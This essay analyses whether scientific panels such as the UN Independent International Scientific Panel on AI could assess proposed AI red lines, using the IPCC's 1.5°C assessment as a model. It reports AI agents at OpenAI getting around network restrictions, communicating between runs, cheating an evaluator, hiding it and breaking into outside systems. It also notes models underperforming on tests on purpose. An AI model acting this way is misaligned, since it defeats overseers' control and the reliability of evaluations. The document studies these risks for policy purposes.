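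According to Fortune (2026), warming peaks at about 1.8°C around mid-century in the most optimistic scenario and reaches 2.6°C by 2100 under current policies. UNEP's director, Inger Andersen, insisted that 1.5°C "is still the goal" but said that the world would now have to approach it from above. The summary of UNEP's *Limiting Overshoot* says the world "must strive to return" below 1.5°C as soon as possible. The IPCC's rule against policy prescription would have prevented its authors from writing that sentence, but the rule does not apply to UNEP.

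Critics of the UNEP overshoot report wanted more ambition. Climate Analytics, a research group that has long advised small island states, complained in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that the report hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels. AOSIS was more worried about how governments would use it. In *Countries Cannot Walk Away From 1.5C* (2026), the alliance declared that 1.5°C is "not an arbitrary goal", that governments cannot abandon it, and that nobody should read the UNEP report as "a verdict on 1.5°C".

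Governments had reasons for choosing 1.5°C. Island states had argued for it as a matter of survival, the parties negotiated it, and a court has since confirmed its standing. AOSIS cites the Paris Agreement commitment first and the court's opinion soon after, and these are its best arguments. But no physical boundary separates 1.5°C from 1.4°C or 1.6°C, and AOSIS itself used to ask for "well below" 1.5°C. The limit is arbitrary in the way a speed limit is, because the authorities could have chosen a slightly different number, but drivers still have to obey the one they chose.

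News coverage of the UNEP report shows how far people have forgotten this. Borenstein (2026), in *Global warming will exceed 1.5-degree limit, UN says in report*, wrote of getting temperatures below "the danger zone" and back to safety. This implies that the danger begins at 1.5°C, but some reefs died at 1°C. Such wording once helped the islands because it made the limit look like a cliff edge. It now works against them, since people who believed it may think there is nothing left to save once warming passes 1.5°C.

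### What an assessment can say about a limit the world is passing

Scientists can still report whether the world has exceeded the limit, which it is about to do, but the answer depends on the measure. According to the Climate Centre, the World Meteorological Organization estimated in May 2026 a 75% chance that warming would average more than 1.5°C over 2026–2030. The IPCC's definition uses a 30-year period instead of five, so the world could exceed 1.5°C by one measure several years before it does by the other.

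Cooling from 1.8°C to 1.5°C would mean removing a net 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, by the rule of thumb that a tenth of a degree corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes. To do this between 2050 and 2100, the world would have to remove about 13 billion tonnes a year more than it emitted. The Special Report's upper estimates of what was achievable, 5 billion tonnes a year from bioenergy with carbon capture and 3.6 billion from new forests, add up to less than 9 billion. Other methods of removal and deep cuts in methane could close some of the gap, but on these figures a return to 1.5°C by 2100 looks doubtful even in UNEP's best case.

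Governments also need a different comparison now. The 2018 report compared a world at 1.5°C with one at 2°C, but a government now has to choose between letting temperatures settle at their peak and paying to bring them down again. The benefits of lowering them depend on which losses can be reversed. Arctic sea ice would recover within decades, but dead reefs might not, and an ice sheet that had begun to collapse could keep raising sea levels for centuries after the air had cooled. Assessors could estimate how much harm lowering temperatures would undo, how much it would come too late to prevent, and how much land and money it would require.

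IPCC scientists could not tell governments whether 1.5°C should remain the goal. The parties to the Paris Agreement never specified what obligations they would have to one another after missing it. The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) interprets their promise to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C as a duty to bring warming back down to that level. A country that doubts large-scale carbon removal might interpret it as a duty to stop further warming as soon as possible and adapt to the result. An assessor who declared the limit dead would be recommending a policy, and so would one who called for a return to it. Even in a neutral study, the word "overshoot" implies that temperatures will come down again.

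AOSIS wants the next IPCC assessment finished in time for the next Global Stocktake, the review of collective progress that governments hold every five years under the Paris Agreement. Shasly had objected to that kind of timetable in Katowice, telling Hickman that scientists needed seven to ten years to produce something sound and that cutting this to five to fit the stocktake would be unfair to science. But even a sound assessment would be of little use to the islands if it arrived after governments had met to decide what to do about the overshoot.

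## AI red lines and the scientific panels that could assess them

Politicians and campaigners have also proposed limits on artificial intelligence (AI), often called red lines. A red line is a use, behaviour or capability of AI that governments declare must not occur. Like the 1.5°C limit, it depends on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable. Nearly all governments made that judgement about warming in a single treaty, whereas legislatures, individual politicians and groups of signatories have each proposed their own red lines for AI, few of which have legal force.

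### Who has drawn the lines

The clearest examples of AI red lines are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. In Article 5, the European Parliament and the member states' governments banned a list of practices, and the first bans took effect in February 2025. Companies may not, for instance, build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet, or use AI to infer employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The ban on manipulative AI applies only if the manipulation causes or is likely to cause "significant harm". Regulators and courts have to decide what counts as significant, much as the parties to the climate convention had to decide what was "dangerous".

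A further ban took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers "nudification" apps, which generate fake nude images of real people, as the European Commission (December 2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The ban also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Legislators added the ban in an amendment that also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

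In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but it has not become law. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people, along with systems that have certain "precursor" traits. An article in the libertarian magazine Reason, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), objects that the bill would cover systems people already use. Also in November, Casar said that a priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.

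The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal without legal force, asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people had signed it when it launched in September 2025. Its organisers gave examples of what could be prohibited, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons or copy itself without human control, but the appeal itself specifies no red lines. The small island states' slogan at Copenhagen had no legal force either, but it contained a number that negotiators could later put into a draft treaty.

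Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, seven weeks before that deadline. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no common risk limits, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026).

Some limits on AI are not red lines in this sense, because no government has declared a general rule. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) noted in its first report that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceed the companies' own risk thresholds. Officials can also stop a particular system. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) describe how a US export-control order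 in June 2026 made Anthropic disable two models worldwide for 18 days. They object that officials imposed and reversed the order at their own discretion rather than through a process set out in law.

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established the panel on 26 August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), in which governments asked for "one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel presents the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly UN meeting of governments, companies and other groups. In its first report, the panel described its role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", the phrase the IPCC uses.

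Governments restricted the panel to non-military uses of AI, so it cannot assess a ban on autonomous weapons or on AI control of nuclear weapons, two of the most often proposed red lines.

The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The members elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa.

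The United States objected to the appointments. Its representative said it would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and called the selection "nontransparent", the Inquirer reported. Ukraine supported the panel but worried about a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

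The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The panel wrote that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems were lacking, and that evidence was accumulating of AI agents (systems that can plan and carry out a task by themselves) violating their instructions. One study cited in the report found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. The panel also described an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before the evidence is good enough or wait until it may be too late.

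They listed several questions they could not yet answer with confidence, including how far AI had increased the risk that someone outside government would deliberately cause a pandemic. They had counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to companies' codes of ethics, but found little evidence of how well these worked.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026. The brief examines an incident between May and July, during cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI. AI agents got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. No human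 directed the individual steps. The panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, an investigation by the evaluation group METR and wider research.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines loss of control as cases where people have no dependable way to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. A government could base a red line on that definition, though the panel did not suggest one. The panel also did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen.

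### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is older than the UN panel and has a narrower subject, the risks of general-purpose AI. The British government commissioned the report at the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023 and chose Bengio as chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026.

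The British government commissioned the report to summarise existing research and specified that it would make no policy or regulatory recommendations. An advisory panel of experts nominated by governments and international organisations comments on the work and advises the chair, but the writers decide what goes into the report. A government can therefore propose a topic or a correction through its nominee but cannot insist on either.

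The two assessments overlap a good deal. At a UN briefing in June 2026, Britain asked how the UN panel would avoid duplicating the safety report. Ressa replied that the panel had relied on it as an important source. The panel's discussion of the evidence dilemma, for instance, cites the safety report's 2026 edition. Bengio also leads both assessments, so a government that consulted both on a red line would not get two fully independent opinions.

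### Whether governments can request a topic or change the text

Governments can suggest topics to the UN panel, but the founding resolution does not oblige it to accept them and lets it issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary". The panel went further in its preliminary report, saying it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Governments have not yet tested this offer. They could also give it a task through another General Assembly resolution, since the Assembly wrote the panel's terms of reference.

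According to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript of the June briefing, the EU proposed nine topics for briefs, including the environment, children, education and cybersecurity. Ressa listed the topics the panel had been discussing, which also included the environment and child safety. The first brief covered none of the topics Ressa named, because the panel chose to respond to the incident at OpenAI. The panel's freedom to choose its topics is useful in a fast-moving field, but it means that a government cannot count on getting the assessment it asks for. The IPCC's members are governments, so the invitation to report on 1.5°C came in effect from its own members, whereas the UN panel's members are individual experts, who could decline a government's request.

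Governments do not approve the UN panel's text. The United Nations describes its findings as "not subject to UN review or approval", and the resolution contains no approval procedure. Bengio told delegates that each member had time to read the whole preliminary report before agreeing to it. Members could not veto the report. They could have a disagreement recorded at the end, but none did.

Before the resolution, some experts had proposed a larger political role. To encourage "political buy-in", *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended an Advisory Council that could amend the report's language, by a two-thirds majority for each change, and approve the final version. The two-thirds rule would have made it harder for one or two members to hold up a text, as Saudi Arabia and Egypt did in Incheon.

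Governments did not adopt this proposal or any other detailed rules for the AI panel. In the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides on procedures, conflicts of interest and the approval of reports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments could not agree on an extensive set of principles for the AI panel and settled for a vague resolution. A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker and colleagues still found it unclear whether states could filter the panel's work or whether the panel set its own agenda.

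According to the UN's statement, governments cannot edit the panel's findings, but they can influence the panel in other ways. They appoint its members and provide much of its money through voluntary contributions. In 2027 they may also decide whether its terms of reference should continue. A government that disliked a finding could withhold funds or argue for ending the panel.

Because the UN panel did not need government approval, it could publish its brief within three months of the incident. But its findings lack the authority that line-by-line approval gives an IPCC summary. The United States had to explain in Incheon why approving a text did not mean endorsing it, whereas a government that rejected the UN panel's findings on a red line could say that it had never agreed to them.

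### No known request to assess a red line

No government or UN body is known to have asked either panel to assess a specific AI red line. About 35 representatives of countries and groups of countries spoke at the June briefing, and none made such a request. Many were more concerned about poorer countries' access to computing power, data and training.

Russia came closest to proposing a ban for the panel to examine, but it asked about safeguards instead. Its representative asked what steps would ensure human oversight of AI, given the development of recursive self-improvement, the capability Casar later proposed to ban. Bengio answered that leading companies planned to build systems that would design their successors, and that AI was writing a steadily growing share of the code in several of them. He added that the subject deserved more attention than the brief discussion in the preliminary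 report.

One of the panel's planned briefs may come closer to assessing red lines. It would cover AI governance instruments and how well they work, and could include bans such as those in the EU's AI Act. The panel has already described some of the harm that the ban on nudification apps is meant to prevent. It stated in its preliminary report that about 99% of deepfake videos, which imitate real people, target women and girls. It has not yet assessed whether the ban would reduce that harm.

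Governments may also need to agree on terms before they can ask about a common red line. According to UN Transcripts, Costa Rica proposed at another UN session that governments work on shared terminology and comparable risk classifications before the next Global Dialogue. The Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027 and will be informed by the panel's next annual report, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The Dialogue's co-chairs must also consult governments on priority areas for international AI governance. These could include red lines, though the resolution does not mention them.

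### Describing options without recommending one

Governments disagree about whether the UN panel should make recommendations. At the June briefing, China and the G77, a group of developing countries, both said they hoped its report would include practical recommendations. India warned the panel against "policy prescription", and Switzerland said that drafting political recommendations was not the panel's role. Bengio told them that the panel made no recommendations because doing so would quickly politicise it, and that governments would have to apply their own values to the evidence.

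The EU and Britain asked how the panel would tell governments that its findings clearly pointed to a need for action. This presupposes that findings alone can show such a need. The panel can report that agents escaped their restrictions, but whether governments should ban a type of agent also depends on what they would lose by banning it and how much risk they will accept. Ressa told delegates that making policy was "your job", but in the same answer said "we recommend, but you must create and implement policies".

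The panel also came close to recommending policies in its preliminary report. It wrote that a "balanced approach" to AI governance would combine binding laws with voluntary measures. It called sustained dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical", and described a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. Few governments would object to more dialogue, but these are judgements about what governments should do, and the last one favours the UN, which created the panel.

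In the September brief, the panel reviewed methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but did not recommend any of them. The press release was less careful, quoting panel member Qinghua Lu as saying, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". UN News presented this as the panel's position in an article that Global Issues republished as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The IPCC had the same problem with the word "benefits" in its 2018 press release. The UN panel's mandate doesn't prevent members from expressing opinions, but readers may mistake those opinions for findings.

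### Whether the panel's definition of AI is political

A more basic criticism is about the panel's definition of AI. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares this definition with earlier ones and finds that mentions of people have gradually disappeared. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it removed "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act also omits those words, though it describes AI systems as "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which implies a designer. The UN panel's definition, "machine systems that, broadly speaking, perceive, learn and act", mentions neither designers nor objectives.

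Salvaggio argues that the panel took a political position in trying to be neutral, because a definition that leaves people out makes it easier to overlook their responsibility. Salvaggio also sees Bengio's influence in the definition. Bengio has warned that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Salvaggio argues that such warnings help the industry by advertising the power of its products.

The first argument is stronger than the second. The definition does direct readers' attention to the machine. But the OECD had dropped "human-defined" almost two years before the General Assembly established the panel, so the trend did not begin with Bengio. Elsewhere in the report, the panel wrote that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm, and Salvaggio approves of that passage. The definition is therefore incomplete, but it does not show that the whole report ignores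 human responsibility.

The omission would matter more if the panel assessed a red line. The EU's bans apply to people and organisations that sell AI systems, put them into service or use them. A line such as "AI must not copy itself" describes only what a machine does, so legislators would still have to decide who is at fault when an AI copies itself. A panel that adopted the same wording could describe the danger well but tell legislators little about whose conduct to regulate.

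Tucker and colleagues question the panel's priorities as well as its procedures. They find it unclear why the preliminary report emphasises the most advanced AI and catastrophic risks over the harm that existing systems already do, and note that this emphasis matches the research interests of some prominent members. They do not doubt those members' integrity, but they want the panel to explain how it ranks topics and to publish each member's interests and the amounts its donors give. The named donors are Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which is private and gets its money from the technology industry. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

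Both co-chairs have also publicly asked governments to adopt red lines, which would give a government that opposed a particular line an obvious reason to question an assessment they had led. Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN in September 2025, and Bengio signed it, several months before they joined the panel. This does not disqualify them, since experts often have opinions about their subject and 38 other members share responsibility for the text.

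## What assessing an AI red line would require

Several conditions helped scientists compare 1.5°C with 2°C of warming:

- a single measurable scale, the global average temperature
- an agreed baseline, the years 1850–1900
- models that researchers could run at both levels of warming
- data that any research group could use
- almost three years between the invitation and the report, which left time for new research
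- a request from the governments that had set the limit

No proposed AI red line meets all of these conditions. Governments and researchers could create some of them. A ban on a particular use of AI needs fewer than a ban on a capability.

### A scale and a baseline

Temperature was a good scale because anyone could measure it and most climate impacts increase with it. AI researchers measure capability with benchmarks, standard sets of questions or tasks, but these quickly become too easy. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Once several systems score close to 100%, a test can no longer show which is the most capable. Some models may also recognise a test and perform worse on purpose, so a low score does not prove that a model lacks a dangerous skill.

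Even a perfect test would measure an AI system's abilities, not the harm they could cause. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the power to restrain AI, points out that research on how AI could cause disasters is at an early stage. This makes it hard to convert a benchmark score into a level of risk, and harder still to set a clear red line. Climate scientists could measure warming and estimate how many reefs would die at each temperature. AI researchers can measure abilities only imperfectly, and they have very little basis for estimating the harm that would follow at each level of ability.

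In Seoul in 2024, governments announced plans to identify the point at which the risk from advanced AI would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations", and hoped to have proposals ready by the next summit, in France (*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, 2025). In 2026, the UN panel found that developers were still defining the thresholds for restricting their own models, without standard tests or outside verification.

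Assessing a ban on a use of AI doesn't require a scale of this kind. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that these jurisdictions' prohibitions on general-purpose AI mostly cover uses, while the international debate on red lines is largely about capabilities. Researchers could start assessing the European ban on nudification apps now by counting apps, images and victims before and after it took effect and comparing the trend with that in countries without a ban. This would be more like studying a smoking ban than like producing the Special Report.

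Choosing a baseline date would be simple, because governments could measure change from the systems in use on a particular day. It is harder to say what would happen without a red line. The Special Report compared two temperatures without having to predict which one the world would reach, but an assessor of an AI ban has to compare the ban with a future in which nobody imposes one.

Experts disagree about that future. In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The participants broadly expected AI to become a better programmer and then gradually take over AI research, but their predictions diverged after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than company researchers. The sample was small and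 partly self-selected, since only some of the 182 people invited took part and some of those had already published on the subject, so it shows the range of opinion better than how common each view is.

### Models, data and time

Economists have built simplified models of how automated research might speed up AI progress, but no group of modelling teams has agreed to test the same red line in several of them, as climate modellers did with the 1.5°C and 2°C limits.

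*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which reports on a workshop, describes the appeal of assessing AI risk the way the IPCC assesses climate change, with independent teams building models and one body drawing the results together. Participants also saw weaknesses in the IPCC. It works by consensus, so governments that prefer low estimates of risk can put pressure on it, and its reports have tended to understate the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of projections. An AI body would face similar pressure from developers, which have commercial reasons to downplay the risks of their systems.

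Climate modelling groups also share their simulations in public archives. By contrast, the UN panel found that government experts mainly see the AI safety test results that developers choose to share.

AI researchers could probably work as fast as the scientists who studied 1.5°C, but their findings would go out of date sooner. In the 2025 interviews, some participants said current systems could handle software tasks of one or two hours. A year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reported that the best systems were completing AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days.

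### A request from governments

A request would be the easiest condition to meet, since governments could agree on one at the UN. United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) describes comparisons between an AI panel and the IPCC as frequent. Most of these comparisons focus on how to set up the panel. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that too much government involvement can damage a panel's credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make its findings irrelevant. The IPCC manages this tension by dividing the work between governments and scientists. In *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, which concerns a planned panel on drug-resistant infections, Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell emphasise getting people to act on the findings and enabling poorer countries to participate meaningfully.

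*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes giving the job to NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and borrows parts of the IPCC's process. A conference could bring experts together quickly, but governments would not have requested its assessment and could therefore ignore it more easily.

Two other proposals bear more directly on red lines because they cover what people might lose through regulation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggested a Commission on Frontier AI that could study, among other things, how regulation affects innovation and who receives the benefits of AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a recommendation by Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis that an international panel report on benefits as well as risks, to engage as many countries as possible. A panel that studied only risks could not describe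 the benefits people would give up under a ban.

### A hypothetical request

The following example is hypothetical. Governments at the UN disagree about whether to adopt a narrow ban on AI that builds better AI, a broad pause on advanced AI, or no ban at all. They send the UN panel this request:

> We invite the panel to report within one year on the likely consequences, up to 2035, of (a) a ban on AI systems carrying out AI research without human direction, (b) a pause on developing any AI system more capable than those now in use, and (c) neither. The panel should assess each option with all countries taking part and with some staying out, and should test more than one definition of each. It should compare the harms avoided, the benefits lost and who would be affected by each, state its confidence in every finding, and recommend none of the options.

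Even this wording involves a judgement about which options deserve attention. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that governments already have enough grounds to hold companies liable for the harm their systems cause. The panel therefore shouldn't treat option (c) as an absence of law. It would have to describe the liability rules that already apply, and governments could add stricter liability as a fourth option. In its September brief, the panel noted difficulties with liability, such as proving what caused the harm and covering losses too large for one company to pay.

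The table divides the request into questions the panel can at least partly answer from existing evidence, questions that need new studies, and value choices the panel should leave to governments.

| | Current evidence | New studies | Value choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions | How much research AI already does at some companies | How the results change with the definition | Which definition to put into law |
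| Detectability | What outsiders can see today | Whether proposed indicators would reveal a breach | How closely governments may watch companies |
| Harms avoided | What has already gone wrong | How much each option would reduce the risk | How much risk to accept |
| Benefits forgone | What existing systems contribute | How long each option would delay new benefits | How much delay to accept for more safety |
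| Who bears each | Where AI companies and computing power are | Effects in poorer countries | Whose losses count most |
| Non-participants | Which countries could undermine a ban | How quickly outsiders would catch up | Whether to accept a ban that rivals ignore |

### Definitions and detection

AI already helps build better AI, so the effect of the narrow ban depends on where governments draw the line. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, where the share of approved code written by AI rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. A ban on AI-written code would outlaw ordinary practice at the company, while one that applied only when no human was involved might prohibit almost nothing, because a company could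 employ someone to approve whatever the system proposed.

Field and colleagues distinguish three stages of AI use in research that could help with the definition. AI first speeds up human researchers, then handles parts of a project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. Option (a) is meant to cover the last stage. The panel could estimate the consequences of stopping at each boundary between stages, but governments would have to choose the boundary.

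A pause also needs a definition. Governments could limit the computing power that developers use to train a model, which is easier to measure than capability. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power, and they can also improve a model after its main training. A fixed limit on computing power would therefore allow more capable systems every year. Limiting capability instead would depend on unreliable tests.

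The pause might still be easier to enforce than the narrow ban. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and a large data centre is hard to hide. Automated research, by contrast, can take place inside a company on systems the public never sees. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep their best AI research systems for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release.

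*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen indicators of what is happening inside companies, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide research spending between people and equipment, and how often AI systems subvert human control. Each indicator has weaknesses, so the paper recommends using several together. Outsiders could estimate a few of them, such as the number of researchers, from public sources. New studies would have to establish whether the indicators could expose a company trying to hide a breach.

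Regulators would also need time to react. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a significant buffer between the capabilities that developers must report and those that would trigger a pause. The paper proposes this for a government-led project, but a ban that applied to private companies could include a similar buffer. If a company had to report when AI did 25% of its research with little supervision and to stop at 50%, a rise as fast as Anthropic's would give regulators about five months.

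### Harms avoided and benefits forgone

The main argument for the narrow ban is that it could prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design ever better successors and compress years of progress into months or less. Whether this could happen depends partly on a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*. Once AI does all the research, every improvement in AI also adds to the research workforce, but new discoveries become harder to make. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added workforce and progress slows. If *r* is exactly 1, progress continues at the same rate, and if it is above 1, progress accelerates.

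Chan, Winter and colleagues cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half. But the estimates rest on limited data and simplified models. The available data also suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing power as models grow.

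This uncertainty affects the comparison more than similar uncertainties did in the Special Report. Errors in the sea level estimates, for example, largely cancelled out in the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C. An error in *r* would not, because it would greatly change the forecast without a ban but hardly change the forecast with one. The panel should therefore give results for several values of *r*, including some below 1. To narrow the range, researchers would need to know how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers.

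An intelligence explosion could cause harm by moving faster than society can adapt, by weakening human control over AI, or by giving one company or state far more power than its rivals. Chan, Winter and colleagues illustrate the first danger with viruses and vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver vaccines. The UN panel could assess much of this, but its mandate excludes military risks, such as a state turning a small lead in AI into a decisive advantage in war. Its assessment would therefore omit one of the main harms that a ban might prevent.

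Past incidents may not support the option people cite them for. The roughly 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident were doing cybersecurity tests, not AI research, so the narrow ban might not have prevented their break-in at Hugging Face. A broad pause might have prevented it, if governments had imposed the pause before OpenAI developed those agents.

People would also give up different benefits under each option. An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures forward by years or decades. Under the narrow ban, human researchers could keep building better AI, so people would lose mainly the acceleration. Under the pause, people would have to wait for any benefit that depended on more capable systems. Neither option would take away existing tools such as AlphaFold, so the success of those tools is weak evidence against a ban. AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million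 proteins, and over 3 million researchers use it.

The narrow ban could also slow AI safety research, because AI systems could do some of that work too. According to Chan, Padarath and colleagues, safety research may be harder to accelerate than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure. The panel could compare a ban that exempts safety research with one that does not.

For the most serious harms, the panel probably could not estimate a probability, but it could calculate a break-even point. Suppose a two-year pause would delay a treatment that saves 100,000 lives a year, resulting in 200,000 deaths, but might prevent a disaster that would kill 100 million people. On average, the pause would save more lives than it lost only if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 0.2 percentage points. Governments could then argue about whether a reduction of that size was plausible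 and, if nobody knew, how cautious to be, which is a value choice.

### Who bears the consequences, and who stays out

The same policy could have different effects in different countries. In occupations exposed to AI, employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by about 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect. A pause might protect young workers in one country and make little difference in another. The panel drew both findings from existing studies, but most research on AI's economic effects comes from rich countries. Poorer countries are often less able to cope with the misuse of AI, but they could also lose a great deal if a pause delayed better medicine or farming. The panel would need new studies to tell which effect was larger.

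The effect of non-participants is harder to estimate for AI than for climate change. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes about the same warming wherever people emit it, so a small country that breaks its climate pledge adds little warming. But a single AI company could defeat the purpose of a red line if it built a system that nobody could control. A ban that only careful developers obeyed might be worse than no ban, because it would let less careful ones take the lead.

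A ban would most need the United States to join, because in 2025 it had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. China had 15% and the rest of the world had 10%, so a ban that every country except the United States joined would cover only a quarter of that computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an analysis that put openly released models four months behind the best closed ones, so those outside a ban might not be far behind the leaders. With less computing power, though, they might take much longer to overtake the leaders than to catch up. The panel could model this for different groups of participants, but whether a government should accept limits that a rival refuses is a political decision.

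### When a red line is a moral prohibition

Some people support a red line because they think the act is wrong, whatever its consequences. Few would want experts to weigh the harm of AI-generated child abuse images against the benefits to those who make them. Others might object to AI designing its successors because they believe people should always direct that work, and no estimate of *r* would change their minds.

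Governments should not ask a panel whether the benefits of such a prohibition outweigh its harms, but they can ask whether it would work, how offenders might avoid it and whether it would catch innocent people. A badly designed ban on abusive images, for example, could stop researchers from testing whether a model produces them. People who hold a principle may want to know how to put it into practice, even if the answer cannot change the principle. The island states mainly argued for 1.5°C as a matter of survival, but they still wanted scientists to compare it with 2°C.

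### When companies hold the evidence

A panel that depends on AI companies for information may see only what the companies want it to see. Reporting rules could reduce this problem. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest requiring companies to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors, and possibly stationing independent inspectors inside companies, as American regulators do at nuclear plants. Because some of the data are commercially sensitive, Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies could report confidentially and governments could combine the figures across the industry.

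Confidential reporting would prevent outside scientists from checking findings based on the data. The panel could publish its methods and totals, and let a few independent reviewers examine the rest. It would also have to look for conflicts of interest among its sources. Chan and Winter's co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel. Their paper is informative partly because of who wrote it, but the panel should not rely on it alone for this request.

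Regulators sometimes reverse the burden of proof, and many proposed red lines would do the same by requiring developers to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability before releasing it. This would produce evidence about released models but could miss systems that companies use only internally, which matter most for the narrow ban.

### When AI changes faster than the report

If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, it grows by a factor of 11 to 64 in two years. A report on the scale of the IPCC's could describe systems that are no longer in use when it is published.

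The UN panel has worked much faster. The agents' activity at OpenAI ended in July 2026, METR and Redwood Research published an investigation in August, and the panel released its brief on 21 September. Over three months, the same doubling times imply growth of only about 35–70%. But the panel was explaining one incident, and much of the evidence was already available. Comparing three policies would take longer, which is why the hypothetical request allows a year.

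A faster assessment may also be less careful. The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", and critics soon found fault with it. Tucker and colleagues question why the panel chose this incident and why it treated a failure of corporate security as a problem with the AI itself. They also object to the brief's language. The panel explained that words such as "goal" and "cheat" did not imply a humanlike mind, but then wrote that agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all".

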